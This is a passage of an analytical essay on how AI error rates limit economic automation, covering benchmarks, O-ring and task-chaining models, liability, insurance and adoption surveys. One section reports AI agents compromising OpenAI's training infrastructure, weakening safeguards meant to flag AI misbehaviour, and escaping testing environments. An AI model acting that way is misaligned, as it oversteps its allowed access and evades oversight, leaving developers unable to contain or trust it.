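| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Success in this table has risen more than sixfold, but failure has fallen only from 97.5 to 84.2 percent. The gain is impressive for a measure of whole projects, but it brings AI hardly any closer to its first nine, or 90 percent reliability. Part of the rise may come from the software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety improved for the newer tests. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best current success rate could well be higher.

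A commenter on the essay by Hong and colleagues breaks down the failures in the earlier results, which covered 240 projects. In 45.6 percent of failures the work was below a professional standard, and in 35.7 percent it was incomplete or malformed. Incomplete or malformed work is easy to deal with because a client can see the problem at once, such as a video with no sound. Poor quality takes longer to judge, particularly for a client who hired a professional because they lacked the skill.

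The choice of tasks and the RLI's strict grading help explain the gap between 15.8 percent on the RLI and 46 percent at OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers give agents work they think the agents can do, and most of it involves code. The RLI's freelance projects include work on sound, images and buildings, and were not chosen to suit AI. An RLI project also counts as a failure if one important part is bad, even if the rest would have saved a freelancer days of work. The RLI is a better guide to how many existing jobs a client could hand over entirely to AI, while OpenAI's data are more informative about what happens once people have learned what to delegate.

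Results also depend on which occupations a test includes. OpenAI designed GDPval, its test of professional work, to cover the economy broadly. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake for anyone who wants to track the best models, because AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and biology, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

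That choice makes sense for comparing the best models, but transforming the economy would have to involve much of the work that GDPx omits. Their point about price matters there too. If an office uses a cheap model because the best one costs more than the task is worth, the cheap model's error rate is the relevant one. Developers would then have to improve reliability and also lower its cost.

### When nobody checks the work

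Organizations that let AI act without review usually limit what it can do. Waymo limits its taxis in this way, and they have stayed in service. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, at least one radiologist read every patient's scan, so a software mistake could eliminate the second reading but not the first.

In a more ordinary example, Fable 5.1 succeeds at making Epoch's charts only "most of the time". That would be far too unreliable for sending payments, but a bad chart does no harm until someone publishes it, and a person can often see that it is bad. If drawing a chart takes 30 minutes and glancing at one takes a minute, the AI saves time as long as it succeeds more than once in 30 tries. Wrong numbers in a good-looking chart are harder to spot, so the numbers need a separate check.

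In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. During training, agents work in containers, software environments that are supposed to isolate them from other systems. OpenAI shut down the container service on July 20 and later restored it with significant extra restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI gave no error rate for the agents involved, but it stopped the work of all of them after this one discovery.

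In October OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes. In November California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their testing environments.

A success rate can miss failures of this kind, because an agent that gets around a security restriction and then finishes its task counts as a success if the judge looks only at the result. Better models won't necessarily do this less often, since getting around a restriction takes some skill. OpenAI responded mainly by limiting what the agents could access and monitoring them more closely. These measures can make unreviewed work safer without making the agents more accurate, but they also remove some of the freedom that made the agents useful.

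Other mistakes are found only after an organization has released the work. OpenAI published a large batch of AI-generated mathematics on October 6. According to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it, and it revised 14 more. Mathematicians could examine these manuscripts in public, and OpenAI could easily withdraw them. A bank that found a sign error a day after its AI agent had sent out payments would have to ask the recipients to return the money.

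## How much reliability a transformed economy needs

AI fails at many real jobs, but how much the economy can change also depends on how the tasks in a job fit together and how much of the economy can function despite mistakes.

### When one bad task spoils the product

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather had made its O-rings, which are rubber seals, brittle and leaky. The accident helped inspire the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts. In this model, the value of a product depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together:

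value = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

V is the value of a perfect product, and each q is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. If each of ten tasks has a quality of 0.99, the product is worth about 90 percent of V.

A mediocre AI can then be a bad deal even if it is free. For example, a product might sell for $100 only if all ten of its tasks go right, with each task done by a worker who earns $6 and gets it right 99 percent of the time. Replacing one worker with a free AI that is right 90 percent of the time saves $6 but lowers the expected value of the product by $8.22. The AI would have to be right at least 92.4 percent of the time to be worth using. If the other nine workers were right only 95 percent of the time, the same replacement would lower the expected value by $5.67, less than the $6 saved, so AI's mistakes cost a firm more when its other workers are more reliable.

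In this example the AI needs little more than one nine of reliability (90 percent). The requirement rises with the number of tasks. If the same $60 in wages covered 100 tasks, and people got each one right 99.9 percent of the time, a free AI would need to get each one right about 99.2 percent of the time. It would need to be even more reliable if a failure did more damage than the loss of one product.

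### The tasks left to people

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans calls this the focus mechanism. His examples include a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can put more care into strategy.

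Better human work can make up for some of the AI's mistakes. Suppose a product is good only if ten tasks are all done right. A worker spends an hour on each task, gets each wrong 1 percent of the time, and can halve a task's error rate by spending twice as long on it. If AI takes over five tasks, the worker can spend two hours on each of the other five. The product is then good as often as before if the AI errs 1.5 percent of the time. If the AI errs 1 percent of the time, as the worker originally did, the share of good products rises from 90 to 93 percent.

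Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' pay can rise under partial automation, because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Gans adds that this depends on demand. If AI makes legal work cheaper and clients don't buy more of it, firms will need fewer lawyers. Pay is also harder to predict once a firm could plausibly automate the whole job.

### Arranging work around an imperfect AI

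Firms can reduce checking by reordering and regrouping tasks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a series of steps. A person has to verify the result of a step done by AI, but when AI does several steps in a row, the person verifies only the last one. A longer chain therefore needs no more checking, but it is more likely to contain an error.

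This simplified version uses invented numbers. A job has ten steps, each of which takes a person 10 minutes. The AI can instead do a chain of steps in a row, after which a person takes 8 minutes to check the result. If the result is wrong, the AI reruns the whole chain and the person checks again. If the AI gets each step right with probability p, a chain of n steps takes 8/pⁿ minutes of human time on average. The table shows the least human time the job can take with the best mix of chains and steps done by hand.

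| AI's success rate per step | Human time for the job |
|---|---|
| 60% | 100 minutes |
| 70% | 79 minutes |
| 80% | 49 minutes |
| 90% | 23 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes |

Until AI's success rate on each step reaches about 63 percent, improving it saves no time. At 70 percent, using AI for a single step still takes 11 minutes of repeated checks, compared with 10 minutes to do the step by hand. But using AI for a chain of three steps takes 23 minutes instead of 30. Demirer and colleagues conclude that improvements in AI may have little effect for a while and then a large one, when longer chains become worthwhile.

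Their data on how people use AI fit the model. AI tends to do steps that are next to each other, and a given kind of step is more likely to go to AI in jobs where AI also does the neighboring steps. AI is used less in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered. A language model supplied the order of the steps for most occupations, but the results were similar for business processes whose steps were ordered by practitioners.

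A person can't always judge a whole chain of steps from the last one. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it made a mistake in the setup, but the final report looked plausible. A reviewer who has to check every step loses most of the benefit of automating the chain.

### Weak links in the whole economy

The economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument about economic growth in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He notes that a desktop computer gives people 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s but hasn't made them 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. He calls such tasks weak links, and expects large gains only after machines take over the vast majority of them.

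Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, and AI takes over eight of them. If people must still do the other two, output per person can rise at most fivefold, even if the AI is instant and perfect, because a person can make five products in the ten hours that one used to take.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the gain when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks:

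new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of total costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in their forecasts.

| Automated share of costs | Output if σ is 0.3 | Output if σ is 0.5 |
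|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| 33% (their figure for work done at a computer) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 2 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |

These figures apply if the labor and equipment in the remaining tasks stay the same. Output would rise further if workers could move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, as in the ten-hour example.

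The table supports the skeptics in one way, because the later nines of reliability bring most of the gains if the last tasks people give up are those in which mistakes do the most harm. But the economy could be transformed before reliability reaches the level in the last row. Doubling output over 20 years would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, and a fivefold rise over the same period would add more than 8. Jones points out that US growth has stayed near 2 percent for 150 years, through electrification and the arrival of computers. Either rise would break with that record, although people would still do a fifth of the work.

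Many weak links also have little to do with errors. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A language model couldn't do either job, even if it never made a false statement.

### How fast the weak links could disappear

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend on how fast machines improve. If the future resembles the history of American private business, growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. To calibrate the model, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a measurement they call "heroic".

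Some critics expect much faster growth than Jones does. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13 percent in 2040 as the fastest of Jones's scenarios and predicts at least 30 percent, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that Jones's model spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests counting AI agents as a new kind of labor that can grow much faster than the human population.

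Coey's objection about bottlenecks applies to reliability. If only errors keep AI out of a trillion dollars' worth of work, AI companies can justify spending hundreds of billions to remove them. The objection is weaker where more research can't remove the bottleneck, such as when the law requires a human signature. Coey admits he has only suggested changes to the model and hasn't built a new one.

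### How much work can tolerate errors

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how often AI does acceptable work. The researchers gave 41 language models text tasks based on more than 6,000 entries in the US government's catalog of job tasks. People with experience of the work then rated the answers. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

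Across all models, 60 percent of answers succeeded, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. Success rates ranged from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in installation, maintenance and repair, where the test covered only the written part of the job. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in spring 2024 to more than 70 percent in summer 2025.

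If that trend continues, models will succeed on 88 to 97 percent of the tasks by 2030, depending on task length. Under the break-even rule, using AI output without review at a 90 percent success rate is worthwhile if an error costs less than ten times what the AI saves. A first draft of a newsletter would meet that condition, but a tax return would not.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, each further nine of reliability (a tenfold cut in failures) would take seven to nine years, compared with 20 to 30 months at Tesla. In their fitted curve, the failure rate falls slightly faster once success rates are high, and they think AI could produce work of average quality almost without fail by 2035. They consider even that projection fast, because it assumes that computing power keeps growing as it has.

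The study may understate AI's abilities because it includes no models from 2026. It may overstate them because the researchers supplied all the information each task required, which an employer would often have to track down, and included only tasks on which GPT-4 judged that AI could save at least 10 percent of the time. The ratings don't measure how much harm a bad answer would do, so nobody can use them to calculate how much of the economy tolerates errors.

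Tax work tolerates few errors. On TaxBench, a test based on real clients' questions and documents, GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded on 78 percent of tries but got only 29 percent of tasks right five times out of five, according to *AI's Reliability Gap*. If the model had a 78 percent chance of success on every task, it would also get five out of five 29 percent of the time (0.78⁵), so its errors seem to have been spread evenly over the tasks. A tax firm therefore couldn't give the model only the kinds of task it always gets right. But errors of this sort are the easiest to reduce by running a model several times and comparing the answers.

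### Who pays for the extra nines

A firm may also decide that more reliability isn't worth its price. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied image-recognition systems, for which good cost data exist. Fairly cheap systems can achieve good accuracy, but near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more. They surveyed 3,778 experts to find out how accurate a system must be for each task, then calculated the cheapest division of work between AI and people.

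If every firm has to build its own system, full automation is the cheapest choice for only 2.4 percent of the pay that goes to visual tasks, and partial automation saves another 8.4 percent. If one system can serve the whole economy, full automation is cheapest for 95.8 percent, because the development cost is shared. An extra nine of reliability that costs $5 million is a bad investment for a firm that would save $200,000 a year, but a supplier with 1,000 such firms as customers can spread the cost to $5,000 each.

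Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run choice, but their figures support this mainly when firms can't share systems. Companies that sell language models already share one model among millions of users, which favors full automation. However, some errors come from a firm's own documents and unwritten habits, and the firm has to pay to fix those itself. Visual tasks are also a small part of the economy, and automating all of them would save less than 4 percent of total pay.

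### Liability, insurance and licensing

The law can change the error rate that a firm accepts, even if the AI stays the same. Suppose AI saves a firm $20 per task, and an error costs a customer $100,000. If the firm has to compensate every victim, it breaks even at an error rate of 0.02 percent. If only one victim in ten gets compensation, it breaks even at 0.2 percent. Stricter enforcement can therefore raise the required reliability by one nine, from 99.8 to 99.98 percent.

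The delay before someone finds an error also matters. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) counts the time during which a firm is liable for an undetected error as part of the cost of verification. People notice at once when a program crashes, but a bad clause in a contract can go unnoticed for years. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of having AI do a task, but verification depends on scarce experts and so increasingly determines what firms can automate.

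Courts have mostly made the lawyers who signed the filings pay for invented citations, but the payments are usually too small to create much demand for reliability by themselves. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over escaped agents targets the developer instead of the user. If developers had to pay for more of the harm, they would have a reason to make their systems more reliable than any single customer would pay for.

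Insurance can make rare, expensive errors bearable. If an AI causes a $1 million loss once in 100,000 tasks, the average cost is $10 per task. A firm that saves $20 per task by using the AI could pay a premium of $15 per task and still gain, and one error would no longer risk bankrupting it. But the insurer needs to know the error rate. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tasks without a loss, by the rule that Lijo applies. Insurers also rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent. If 1,000 customers use the same model, a faulty update could lead all of them to file claims in the same week, so the insurer would have to charge more or limit its coverage.

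Licensing can keep a person in a job no matter how rarely AI makes mistakes. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* contrasts accountants with bookkeeping clerks, whose numbers the US government expects to fall by 6 percent in a decade. An accountant signs audits that banks and regulators rely on, and can be held legally liable if they are wrong. If the law requires a six-minute review of work that used to take an hour, output per accountant can rise at most tenfold. More reliable AI can't raise that limit while the rule stands, but lawmakers might change the rule in response.

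### Whether errors explain the slow effects so far

*AI's Reliability Gap* argues that unreliability helps explain why AI's effects on the economy have been so small. One piece of evidence is a survey of 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, reported in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In December 2025 a version of Claude interviewed them about their hopes and worries, and Claude sorted the answers. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7 percent, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3 percent and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9 percent.

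The survey shows that many users notice errors and find checking a burden, but not that errors keep firms from using AI. The respondents were individuals who already used Claude, so the survey probably missed people who gave up on AI because of its mistakes or never tried it. Respondents could also name several worries, and about 81 percent said AI had taken a step toward what they wanted from it.

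Surveys of firms are more relevant, but they disagree. *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them* (Ellison, 2026) takes the figures in its title from a Cisco survey of large customers. It also cites S&P Global's finding that 31 percent of organizations had at least one agent in regular use. The surveys probably asked different kinds of firms and counted different things.

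Ellison blames unreliability for the gap between testing and use, and quotes an Amazon director who agrees. But the research firm Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Only the risk controls are plainly about errors, though the other two reasons could partly reflect them, since checking costs money and mistakes reduce a project's value.

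Software is a useful test because programmers adopted AI early. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a 2026 study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which coding agents raised coding activity by 180 percent but product releases by only 30 percent. The essay cites this as a sign that slow adoption doesn't fully explain AI's limited economic impact.

Weak links could produce the same result without any errors. Suppose writing code is 36 percent of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast but speeds up nothing else. Releases then rise by 30 percent even if the code is perfect. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much of the remaining time went to reviewing and fixing AI's code, and how much went to work that didn't involve AI, such as deciding what to build.

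National productivity figures are a less precise measure. Syverson (2026) reports in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate of the 1995–2004 boom. It then rose and fell sharply around the pandemic, which he attributes mostly to measurement problems. If AI saved 20 percent of the time on a tenth of all work, output per hour would rise by about 2 percent. Spread over four years, that would add half a percentage point a year to growth, which is easy to miss among such swings. Even a return to the growth rate of the late 1990s would be an ordinary boom rather than a transformation.

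AI can therefore be useful even when the gains in these figures are small, and the figures don't show what is limiting its impact. Firms may also spend years reorganizing before a new technology raises their productivity, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

### Telling the causes apart

Errors are one of several possible explanations for AI's limited economic impact. Mertens and colleagues mention regulation and the costs of giving AI the information it needs and of fitting a general system to a particular firm. Managers may also stick to familiar methods. Karpathy's complaint that agents couldn't remember what people told them suggests another cause, since even a careful employee would be of limited use if they never learned the firm's habits.

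Each explanation predicts that firms will let AI work unreviewed more often under different circumstances:

| Main obstacle | Unreviewed use should rise most when |
|---|---|
| Errors | a new model fails less often at the same price |
| Integration | a firm has no old software to connect to the AI |
| Regulation | the same AI is available under looser rules |
| Cost | the price falls and the quality stays the same |
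| Habit | new managers take over the same work |
| No learning on the job | the AI can retain what it learns about the firm |

Some of these comparisons are already possible. Demirer and colleagues cite an experiment that gave startups the same AI tools and training and varied only what the founders learned about reorganizing work around AI. They say the results fit the view that firms benefit from technology mainly when they reorganize. Waymo has grown slowly despite a good safety record, which shows that fewer errors don't guarantee fast adoption.

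A comparison within one firm would better test whether errors are what limits adoption. Suppose an insurer uses the same model to sort mail and to approve claims, with the same staff and software. If errors are the main obstacle, the insurer should let AI sort mail without review long before it lets AI approve claims without review. If integration or habit is the main obstacle, both changes should come slowly. The firm would have to record which outputs people reviewed, what they corrected, and why it stopped any project. Gans calls for related data, including how workers spend their time before and after adoption and how good their remaining work is.

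Even good records wouldn't show exactly how much each obstacle is to blame, because the obstacles affect one another. A model that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer safeguards, so it costs less to install, and connecting a model to better records prevents some of its mistakes.
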